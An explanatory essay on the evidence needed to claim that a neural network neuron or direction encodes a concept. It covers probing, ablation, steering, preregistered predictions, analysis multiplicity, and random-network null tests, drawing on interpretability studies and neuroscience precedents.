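# Evidence standards for claims that a neuron or direction encodes a concept

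## What it means to say that a unit or direction encodes a concept

Neural networks, the programs behind current language and image models, turn their input into lists of numbers and transform those lists step by step to produce an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, and they often report that part of a network "encodes" a concept. The part may be a single neuron, such as the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, or a pattern across a layer that separates true statements from false ones. Retesting has supported some of these findings and shown that others depended on the dataset, the method or chance. Much of the confusion about them comes from the word "encodes", which covers at least five different claims, each needing its own evidence.

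### Activations, neurons and directions

A network has layers, and each layer contains many simple components called neurons. For a given input, every neuron outputs one number, its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but suppose that one has only three. In this example, the sentence "The film was a delight" produces the activation (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and "The film was a bore" produces (1.0, 2.0, 0.0).

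A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer. An input's score on a direction is the dot product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. On the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the first sentence scores 0.6 × 2.0 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 2.0, and the second scores 0.6. If favourable reviews in general score high on this direction and unfavourable ones score low, a researcher may say that it encodes sentiment. A single neuron is a special case. The middle neuron corresponds to the direction (0, 1, 0), and an input's score on it is the neuron's own activation.

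### From neurons to directions

Early interpretability work studied neurons one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) links this habit to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. But many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such cases are common. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, the explanations captured more than half the variation in activation for only about 5,200 neurons, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

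One explanation is that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe each concept, or "feature", as having its own direction. A layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five concepts into two dimensions. When every concept was usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged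 as a pentagon.

Representing more concepts than there are dimensions causes interference, which affects how scores should be read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three concepts in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 1, the three scores are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative scores to zero recovers the correct values exactly. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input. The survey also shows that a poor result from a simple readout does not prove that a concept is absent. For example, one number can represent two concepts as the first minus the second. If the two are independent and equally common, the best linear readout explains only half of each one's variation, however rare they are. A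 readout that treats positive and negative values separately comes close to explaining all of it as the concepts become rarer.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. If two neurons store one concept each and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere with each other. Bricken and colleagues give an example of another cause, in which a single on-off neuron must help predict which of four equally likely, mutually exclusive things comes next. The error is lower when the neuron fires for two of them (about 0.7) than when it fires for one (about 0.8). According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

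Recent work has also partly restored the case for using neurons as units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few components Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They kept a chosen set of neurons, fixed the others at their average activations, and checked whether the model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly the full effect, matching the best results from learned directions. Earlier comparisons measured each block's output, after the network has mixed its neurons together, which put neurons at a disadvantage. Measuring the neurons before that mixing made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. The result is about how few neurons a computation needs, and many of those neurons could still do other things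 on other inputs.

### Finding a candidate and testing it

A researcher can start from a part of the network and ask what it does, or start from a concept and look for the part that encodes it. The oldest method of the first kind is to run many texts or images through the network, collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and name what they have in common.

For the second kind, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. *Sparse* probes are limited to a few neurons, which helps to show which neurons carry the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used them to locate a neuron that responds to French text. Another method, which needs less compute, averages the activations for inputs with the concept and subtracts the average for inputs without it. With one sentence on each side, the film example gives (2.0,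 0.5, 1.0) − (1.0, 2.0, 0.0) = (1.0, −1.5, 1.0). This direction also separates the two sentences, but it differs from the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) used earlier, so two methods can find different directions for the same concept. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a third method, which scores the model's outputs for the concept and searches for the direction that best moves the score.

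Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions without a concept chosen in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the directions used. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 directions. The directions have no labels, so somebody still has to decide what each one means.

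All of this produces candidates. To test whether a candidate matters, researchers change the activations while the model runs:

- **Ablation** removes a unit's or direction's contribution. The "delight" sentence scores 2.0 on (0.6, 0, 0.8), so subtracting 2.0 times that direction leaves (0.8, 0.5, −0.6), which scores zero. Many researchers substitute an average value instead, since zero may be abnormal for the network.
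- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction. Adding three times the direction raises the same sentence's score from 2.0 to 5.0.
- **Patching** replaces part of the activation with the corresponding part from another input, for instance giving the "delight" sentence the score that "bore" produced.

In each case the evidence is what happens to the model's output.

### Five claims in one word

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

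In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer five principles. They say researchers should (1) treat the choice of neuron, direction or circuit as a hypothesis, (2) distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses, (3) distinguish the fact that a part matters from what it does, then (4) ask how the parts depend on one another and (5) ask what stays the same across conditions, revising the first choice if necessary. They base all five on the warning that every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it.

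| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Principle in Hu and colleagues | Criterion in Harding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability: a probe can read the concept out | Success on inputs outside the probe's training set | 2 | Information |
| Selectivity: the unit responds to the concept and little else | Activations across a wide range of inputs | 1 | None |
| Use: the model relies on the information | Ablation or patching changes the output | 2 | Use, misrepresentation |
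| Role: the unit does a specific job | The predicted changes occur, and others do not | 3 and 4 | Partly covered by use |
| Generality: the same holds in other models | Repetition in separately trained models | 5 | None |

The readability of a concept Z can be expressed in bits. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations. A probe's average error on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy, is, in expectation, at least the uncertainty that remains after seeing them, so H(Z) minus that error is a lower bound on the information the activations carry about Z. For a yes-or-no concept that holds half the time, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an error of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about it. The network may not use any of this information. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require.

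Information can be decoded from a group of neurons even if none of them is individually selective for it. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what task an animal was doing after they excluded the individually selective neurons. A neuron can also be highly selective but have little effect on a model's predictions. Shi and colleagues report that ablating one French-text neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

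Harding sets a demanding test for whether a model uses the information. Ablation should reduce the information available to every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it, and should leave probes for other properties almost unchanged. The output must also get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If ablating grammatical number moves both to 50%, that supports the claim. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output still agrees with a singular subject, so the ablation probably damaged something other than grammatical number.

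The misrepresentation criterion applies the same logic to errors. Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would edit the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, change nothing else, and see whether BERT becomes more likely to accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Even if a definition of representation doesn't need this criterion, the experiment is worth doing, since few rival explanations predict that changing "verb" to "noun" would correct that particular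 mistake.

Showing that a unit or direction plays a role in a computation takes more than showing that intervening on it changes the output. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing stops at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. Hu and colleagues use this case to show that a sudden intervention can disturb other regions downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the silenced region does. In neural networks, ablation can also understate a component's role, because later components can partly compensate for its loss.

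A good test of a unit's role therefore predicts which change should follow when the unit is altered. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and rescaled one neuron that seemed to help the model name a capital. In most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as expected if the neuron contributes to the last step from Texas to Austin. A group of neurons labelled "state" had a label that looked as reasonable as the others, but in the Dallas example it was the only one of six groups whose steering left the top answer unchanged.

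All the evidence described so far could come from a single trained network, so it doesn't establish that a claim holds for other networks. Whether it does also depends on what the claim is about. Two networks might carry out the same computation with different neurons, and then a claim about the computation would hold for both, but a claim about neuron number 8,079 would not.

### The precedent in neuroscience

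Neuroscientists had to make many of these distinctions first. In the 1960s the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" units, brain cells that stand for complex things such as faces. In a 1969 lecture Jerome Lettvin joked about cells for one's grandmother. Recordings from monkeys soon revealed neurons that fire for faces, which made the idea seem more plausible. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) attributes the decline of the grandmother cell idea not to disproof but partly to the fact that nobody had settled whether such a cell should respond to one person or a whole category, and to the sight of her alone or her voice as well.

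Later recordings showed how easily a label can go beyond the evidence. A neuron in a human patient became known as the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" because it responded to different pictures of the actress. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow but did not respond to Aniston standing beside Brad Pitt. In macaques, *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective neurons also respond to places where a body suggests a face should be, even when something else is there.

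Meanwhile, the field had shifted its attention from single cells to population codes, in which many neurons jointly carry the information. Face cells remained relevant, since stimulating or silencing face-selective areas alters how animals and people perceive faces. But finding out what these areas compute took separate experiments, and the answer is still changing. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) modelled each macaque face cell's response as a dot product between the image's features and the cell's preferred direction, the same arithmetic as in the film example. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, a typical cell's direction for faces matched its direction for other objects, and the response served to detect faces. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face direction reversed along the main dimensions, and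 the cells began to tell one face from another. In one of the two areas they studied, 62% of cells clearly showed this reversal. Averaging over the whole response would have blurred the two stages together.

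## Stating the claim and fixing the test in advance

Researchers can defend the claim that a direction encodes sentiment against almost any experimental result. If ablating the direction changes nothing, they can suggest that the model has a spare copy of the information. If a probe fails on new reviews, they can suggest that the reviews were unusual. To avoid this, they have to decide which results would count against the claim before seeing any, and much of the effort goes into making the claim specific enough to do so.

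### From a vague claim to one that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, present four versions of a claim about "feature-selective" neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, such as curves in images. In the "very weak" version, these neurons are the foundation of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined.

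The "weak" version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This prediction could fail but rarely would, because a network with thousands of neurons may contain some selective ones by chance, and the prediction gives no number to compare with. Selective neurons could also exist in a network that doesn't use them.

In the "average" version, selectivity is necessary for the network to reach its best accuracy, so ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This prediction can be tested, but ablating neurons of any kind might lower accuracy, so a drop would not show that selectivity in particular is necessary.

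The "strong" version fixes this. Ablating curve neurons should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. On a rival account, the network relies on selectivity spread across many neurons, so removing a curve *direction* should do more damage than ablating single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also say the strong version separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems overstated, since both experiments remove something, and Leavitt and Morcos themselves point out that ablating single neurons cannot show that selectivity is sufficient.

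The claim "Direction *d* encodes sentiment" is about as vague as the claim about foundations. A strong version, with invented numbers, might look like this.

| Part of the claim | A definite version |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Place | The output of layer 15, at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the review |
| Direction | The average activation for 1,000 favourable film reviews minus the average for 1,000 unfavourable ones |
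| Test data | 2,000 new reviews of restaurants and appliances, half of them favourable |
| Predicted effect | Setting every review's score on *d* to the average lowers the model's accuracy at labelling reviews by at least 20 percentage points |
| Predicted non-effect | The same change lowers accuracy on subject-verb agreement by less than 2 points |
| Rival explanation | *d* responds to emotive words such as "great" and "awful", regardless of context |
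| Test against the rival | In 400 pairs like "The food was not great" and "The food was not awful", the second sentence scores higher at least 80% of the time |
| Pass mark | All three thresholds |

The token position matters because the text has not yet given a verdict halfway through "The film was a delight". The row on subject-verb agreement follows Hu and colleagues' advice to state where and when an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same. The "not great" pairs are useful because "not great" should score higher than "not awful" if *d* responds to emotive words, but lower if it responds to sentiment. Passing all three thresholds would support the claim that this model uses *d* when it judges reviews, though not that any other model does.

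*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes another benefit of writing the numbers down first. A claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one.

### How free choices produce findings

Somebody else could have filled in almost every row of that table differently. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so three plausible token positions and two ways of computing a direction already give 192 candidates. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a direction unrelated to sentiment, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Attempts on the same model are not really independent, so the true figure will differ, but it still grows with every attempt.

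A researcher who tries layer 12, sees nothing, and then finds a clear effect at layer 15 may honestly believe that layer 15 was the sensible place to look. Leavitt and Morcos call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology. Other examples are whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which conditions to combine. Picking out striking examples by eye adds more such choices. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the researcher records the hypothesis, the analysis and the pass mark before seeing the data used for the test.

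In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much reasonable choices can matter in the study of circuits, which are sets of connections inside a network that are supposed to produce a particular behaviour. The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale's preregistered plan varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, the way of ablating the rest of the network, and the metric for judging how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour. Every option came from a published implementation.

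One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 1,320 combinations. Applying four metrics and three size thresholds to each gave 15,840 analyses. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so 7,561 produced a result. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (small, medium or large).

A "flip" is a pair of analyses that lead to different statements, and the flip rate is the chance that two different analyses picked at random from this grid form such a pair. If *n* of the *N* analyses produce a given statement, the chance that both picks produce it is *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]. The flip rate is 1 minus the sum of these chances over all the statements, which came to 0.73. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, was that a large circuit lies in the early layers. The next, from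 28%, was that a small one lies in the late layers.

Agreeing on a metric lowers the flip rate by about 0.14, to 0.59. Agreeing on any other single choice lowers it by no more than about 0.03. Much of the disagreement is about the size of the circuit. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27. This figure better estimates how often analysts would disagree about *where* the behaviour happens, and it is still more than one pair in four. Any two circuits tended to succeed on different sentences, with agreement barely above chance, so they were not different routes to the same behaviour.

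The study covers circuits in one model on one task, so the 0.73 flip rate can't be assumed to hold for single directions. Finding a direction involves fewer choices than finding a circuit, so the result may be more stable. But it still depends on the layer, dataset, method and metric, and the same kind of study could be run on directions with fairly few resources.

Mahale's result also shows a limit of preregistration. Committing to one analysis stops a researcher from choosing the most flattering of many, but it doesn't reveal whether an equally reasonable analysis would have given another answer. To find out, a researcher can register a set of defensible analyses and report how many agree. Mahale proposes this as a rule for evidence that companies submit to regulators. For the circuits, 41% of analyses supported the same statement, below the 80% that even the loosest version of the rule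 required.

### Two proposals for a common standard

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism and registers it, and only then generates the data to test it, using models that played no part in forming the prediction. The researcher then intervenes at several strengths, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds under new conditions with every setting frozen.

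Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of their internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen positive case outranked a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time. Altering the weights behind the supposed mechanism broke it in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The most reassuring result may be that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, since a procedure that approved every hypothesis would be useless.

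A researcher can train hundreds of small recurrent networks, but someone studying a large language model usually has only that model, or a few related ones. Testing on new prompts is the obvious substitute for testing on new models, though it supports a narrower claim.

The other proposal, from Lin and Liu (2026) in *Position*, is that a paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions that connect its experiment to that claim. They distinguish these assumptions from the usual measures of success. Ablation measures what changed, but whether the result supports the proposed explanation depends on conditions that the measurement doesn't check.

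For a probe followed by ablation, they list three such conditions. The concept must sit in single neurons or a small part of the activation space, the ablation must remove all of it, and any change in behaviour must come from removing the concept rather than from a side effect. In the sentiment example, suppose that ablating *d* changes nothing. The model may not use sentiment, or it may also represent sentiment along other directions. A reader who knows the researchers assumed a single direction can see that both explanations are possible.

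Lin and Liu want authors to:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- give the assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited 30 existing papers. Two coders found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Depending on how disagreements were resolved, between 19 and 26 of the papers treated a measure of success as causal support without separately stating their assumptions.

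This audit is weaker than it looks because its coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen an assumptions section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about how much a paper disclosed, with an agreement score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A smaller audit is more informative because its one coder searched the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated assumptions section, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu picked those ten papers by hand and do not present them as a representative sample.

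They also respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, saying that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Another objection is that authors will paste in standard wording. They can only ask reviewers to tell real assumptions from filler. That risk is serious because a list of assumptions is easy to write. A numerical prediction fixed in advance is harder to fake because readers can see if it turns out wrong.

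### What fixed predictions caught in 2026

Language models doing long calculations sometimes get one plus or minus sign wrong and then carry out the remaining steps correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied where this happens in five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,000 solutions to choose the layers, a "sign direction" and the pass marks. Before scoring 2,253 new solutions, they froze six predictions for each model in git, which records each version of a file. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed.

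One of Agarwal and colleagues' successful predictions was that subtracting the sign direction would do almost nothing in Microsoft's Phi-4, even though that model had the clearest localisation of the five. Its push towards the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 97% of errors on one task and 100% on the other. Subtracting the direction flipped about 4% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs in the new solutions, compared with 13 out of 14 on one task in Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the models, a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923. If they had not recorded the prediction, a sceptic could have attributed the Phi-4 result to a badly chosen direction or dose.

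Subtracting the direction from *correct* solutions also tested what it represents. In Llama's determinant calculations, this made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong, but none of 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore encodes "minus" rather than "mistake", but an experiment on errors alone could easily have led to the wrong label.

For one of the six misses, in Qwen, the authors report that the expected pattern appears one layer later. They may be right, but this is the problem of choosing between layer 12 and layer 15 again. Because they had named the layers in advance, the result counts as a miss and the explanation as a new hypothesis.

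*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. None of the studies fully supported its hypothesis. The first tested whether a network trained to predict the flow represents physical quantities better than an untrained copy. The trained network did better by the required margin on three of five quantities. That would have been enough, but the plan also required an improvement on one particular quantity, the share of the area dominated by rotation. The gain there was 0.05, short of the required 0.20. Dropping that requirement afterwards would have changed the result from "not supported" to "partially supported", but the relaxed rule would also have passed a network trained on invented dynamics with no real physics.

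The second study tested whether a common training penalty makes the total amount of rotation less prominent in a network's main directions. The plan required a drop of at least 0.20 in each of two types of network. One type passed easily. For the other, the networks Modgil had used while exploring showed a drop of 0.26, but newly trained networks that differed only in their random seeds showed a drop of 0.15. The plan had specified new networks, so the hypothesis failed.

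In the third study, Modgil designed networks with separate controls for the overall strength of the flow and for its "shape", roughly the balance between large and small swirls. The strength control worked in every run of the main design. The shape control worked in three of five runs, below the pass mark of four. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, from 15% to 95%.

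The finding in the paper's title has a weaker status than these because Modgil found it while exploring and labels it as exploratory. In some earlier networks, a direction predicted the shape of the flow with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but moving the activations along it barely changed the output. This illustrates the difference between being able to read a concept from a direction and the network using that direction.

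The most detailed record is in *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026). Li and Sreedhar trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lost the rule. One model got 94% of such test items right by training step 925 and almost none by step 3,500. They registered predictions about when this loss happens and whether editing the training data could cause or reverse it. Of the 42 predictions they report on, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. They had also named seven results that would count heavily against their account, and two occurred.

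A researcher could hide failed predictions by calling them "unscoreable", so Li and Sreedhar fixed the conditions for that label in advance. They score a prediction only if the measurement passes its own checks and, where they edited the training data, unrelated abilities stay intact. At one level of editing, the rule disappeared in all three runs, as they had predicted. But in two of those runs the model also got worse at two unrelated abilities, so they did not count the result as a success.

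Their theory predicted which rules survive by comparing how often the training text supports a rule with how often it supports the competing pattern. Both of its registered predictions failed. They then discovered that their counting program had found no girls' names in the web text, but they still reported both predictions as failed.

A record of predictions is also more informative if it states a confidence for each one, because readers can then judge whether the authors were overconfident as well as whether they were right. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) gave confidences for its 14 predictions, of which 7 held, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results.

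### Objections to preregistration

Much of interpretability is exploration, and nobody can register a hypothesis they haven't thought of yet. Leavitt and Morcos accept this, and call intuition an indispensable first step. But researchers can say which of their results are exploratory. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis in a table as preregistered, planned after earlier results but with the decision rule written before running, exploratory, or a pilot to choose the design. Researchers can then test the promising results on data they set aside. This is harder when the behaviour is rare. Agarwal and colleagues had to give Google's Gemma 4,050 determinant problems to collect 218 sign errors, which they then had to divide between exploration and testing.

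Readers may also doubt that the plan came first, because the date on a git commit comes from the author's own computer. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that the only record of when its authors froze their plan is in their private repository. They published a hash, a short code computed from the file, which lets readers check that a copy of the plan is unaltered but not when it was written. Authors can also rewrite a commit history, as Asjad (2026) did for *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* after finishing the analysis, to tidy up author names. Asjad disclosed this and deposited a copy in a public archive, which gives the deposit an independent date.

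A public registry shows when a hypothesis was registered, but it can't prove that the researchers hadn't already seen the results. The study in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered on the Open Science Framework on 9 May 2026, and the researchers stated that they had already seen one model's accuracy on two of the tests. Their experiments cost less than five dollars in computing time. At that price, a less honest team could run everything first and then register the winning hypothesis. Many tests of a single direction cost just as little.

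Test material created after the authors froze the plan offers better protection. Asjad wrote 20 new programs after committing the analysis plan, and Modgil trained new networks. A Registered Report is stricter still, because reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects the data. Workshops at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference tried this kind of review in 2020 and 2021, but none of the 2026 studies described here used it. Reruns by outsiders also help, because readers don't have to trust anyone's dates.

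The hardest objection to answer is that a registered study can give an exact answer to the wrong question. Asjad wanted to know whether language models that clean up machine-recovered code work out variable names from the code or rely on memory. The plan called for a statistical test on five pairs of results, with a threshold of *p* < 0.05. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of positive and negative differences, so the smallest *p* the two-sided test can give is 2/32, or 0.0625, and no result could have passed. The first version of the ablation was meant to break the links between uses of the same variable, but it renamed each variable consistently, so every link survived. Asjad confirmed none of the registered hypotheses and reported both mistakes.

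A test that cannot fail can be hard to notice. McCann set four thresholds for a full description of a small network, then found that three of them meant very little within that network. One test compared the network's weights with a description built from the same weights. The other two compared quantities that are mathematically equal, apart from rounding. The fourth, the only real test, failed with an error 1.74 times the limit.

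Even a sound plan can specify a misleading comparison. Mahale registered a comparison between discovered circuits and random ones. The discovered circuits appeared less stable, with a flip rate of 0.73 against 0.68, because very large random circuits all produce the same statement, which lowers their flip rate. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, at 0.27 against 0.42. Mahale reported both comparisons and explained why the registered one misleads.

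A public plan lets readers compare what researchers tested with what they claim, though preregistration doesn't ensure that the question is a good one. Researchers can also catch many of these faults by trying out the test before they finalize the plan, to check that it can both pass and fail. For the sentiment direction, they could compute a second direction from reviews with shuffled labels. If it also meets the thresholds, the thresholds are too low. They should also check the model's starting accuracy. If the model labels only 60% of reviews correctly, its accuracy can fall only ten points before it reaches chance, so the predicted drop of 20 points can't occur however well the direction encodes sentiment.

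## Comparing the result with chance

A probe that outperforms a coin flip or a probe trained on shuffled labels has detected a real pattern, but the pattern may not depend on anything the network has learned, because probes can also detect many concepts in untrained networks.

Suppose the three-neuron network from the film example is untrained, so its weights are still random. It might turn the word "delight" into (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and "bore" into (−0.9, 0.4, 0.1). These numbers are arbitrary, but if each word always produces the same ones, a probe can learn to tell the words apart. A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) gives "delight" a score of 1.5 and "bore" a score of −1.3. If a researcher averages the activations over all the words in a review, the review's score is the average of its words' scores. The probe is then counting favourable and unfavourable words, and the network supplies only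 a consistent code for each word. Deeper random layers distort this code and mix in neighbouring words, but much of it survives.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for meaningful features in the individual dimensions of three recent language models, repeated on copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 trained and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68. About half of Mistral's apparent gain over chance was therefore present without any training.

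### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of spots tested, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT. They gave its weights random values, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and found several directions that correlated "significantly" with sentiment. To guard against such findings, they propose a test with four steps:

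1. Choose a null model, such as the same network with random weights.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy on new data.
3. Create *B* copies of the null model, each with different random values, and rerun the whole method on every copy, including training a new probe.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of copies that did at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

If 2 of 99 random copies match the real network, *p* is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. The 1 is added to both numbers to count the real network as a member of the group. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any rank in that group, so *p* would be 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. A threshold of 0.05 therefore still allows some false positives, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation.

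The number of copies limits how small *p* can be. With *B* = 20, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a network passes at 0.05 only by beating all 20 copies. Testing several layers requires many more copies, because the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, the threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, so *B* + 1 must be at least 240 and the researcher needs at least 239 copies.

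Researchers can reduce the computation needed by treating the choice of layer as part of the method. They compare the best layer of the real network with the best layer of each random copy. This is a single test, so 19 copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. The conclusion is narrower, because the test doesn't show which other layers would also pass.

### Three experiments with random networks

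Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three concepts, with 20 random copies for each. They scored every probe by ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the data, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth has been the test set.

For sentiment, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. Probes on all the trained layers beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. A probe's success in this set-up is therefore very weak evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because averaging over words lets the random networks benefit from word counting, which is a strong strategy for film reviews, and the trained model's advantage over them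 did grow in the later layers.

For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, they probed the activation for each word in 500 sentences. The middle layers passed, but they beat random networks by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so with 20 copies these results could not have passed a Bonferroni correction. However, earlier work had also found that parts of speech are easiest to read in the middle layers, which makes it less likely that these layers passed by chance.

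The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents where places are. The probes predicted latitude and longitude from its activations for place names. This time the null model had the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each word or piece of a word, but randomised versions of the blocks that process them. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than guessing, so beating a guess would not have shown that the later layers add anything. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. With 20 copies, the *p*-value is 0.048 whether the trained model beats them all by a little or a lot, so the gap is worth reporting as well.

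The paper's text is inconsistent about how the random blocks affect R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. It gives an R² of about 0.12 for the embeddings, then describes the random blocks as *decreasing* it to about 0.38, which is a higher value. The effect of the random blocks is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between trained and random blocks in the final layers doesn't depend on it.

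### What each null model rules out

The place-name experiment used a different null model from the other two because it was designed to answer a different question. A result can be better than chance under one null model but not under another, so a claim of "better than chance" means little unless the researcher specifies the null model.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a pass counts against | What could still explain the pass |
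|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the texts | The probe is fitting noise | The words alone give the concept away |
| Random weights throughout | The network's design and a consistent code for each word | Any consistent code would do | Trained embeddings already contain the concept |
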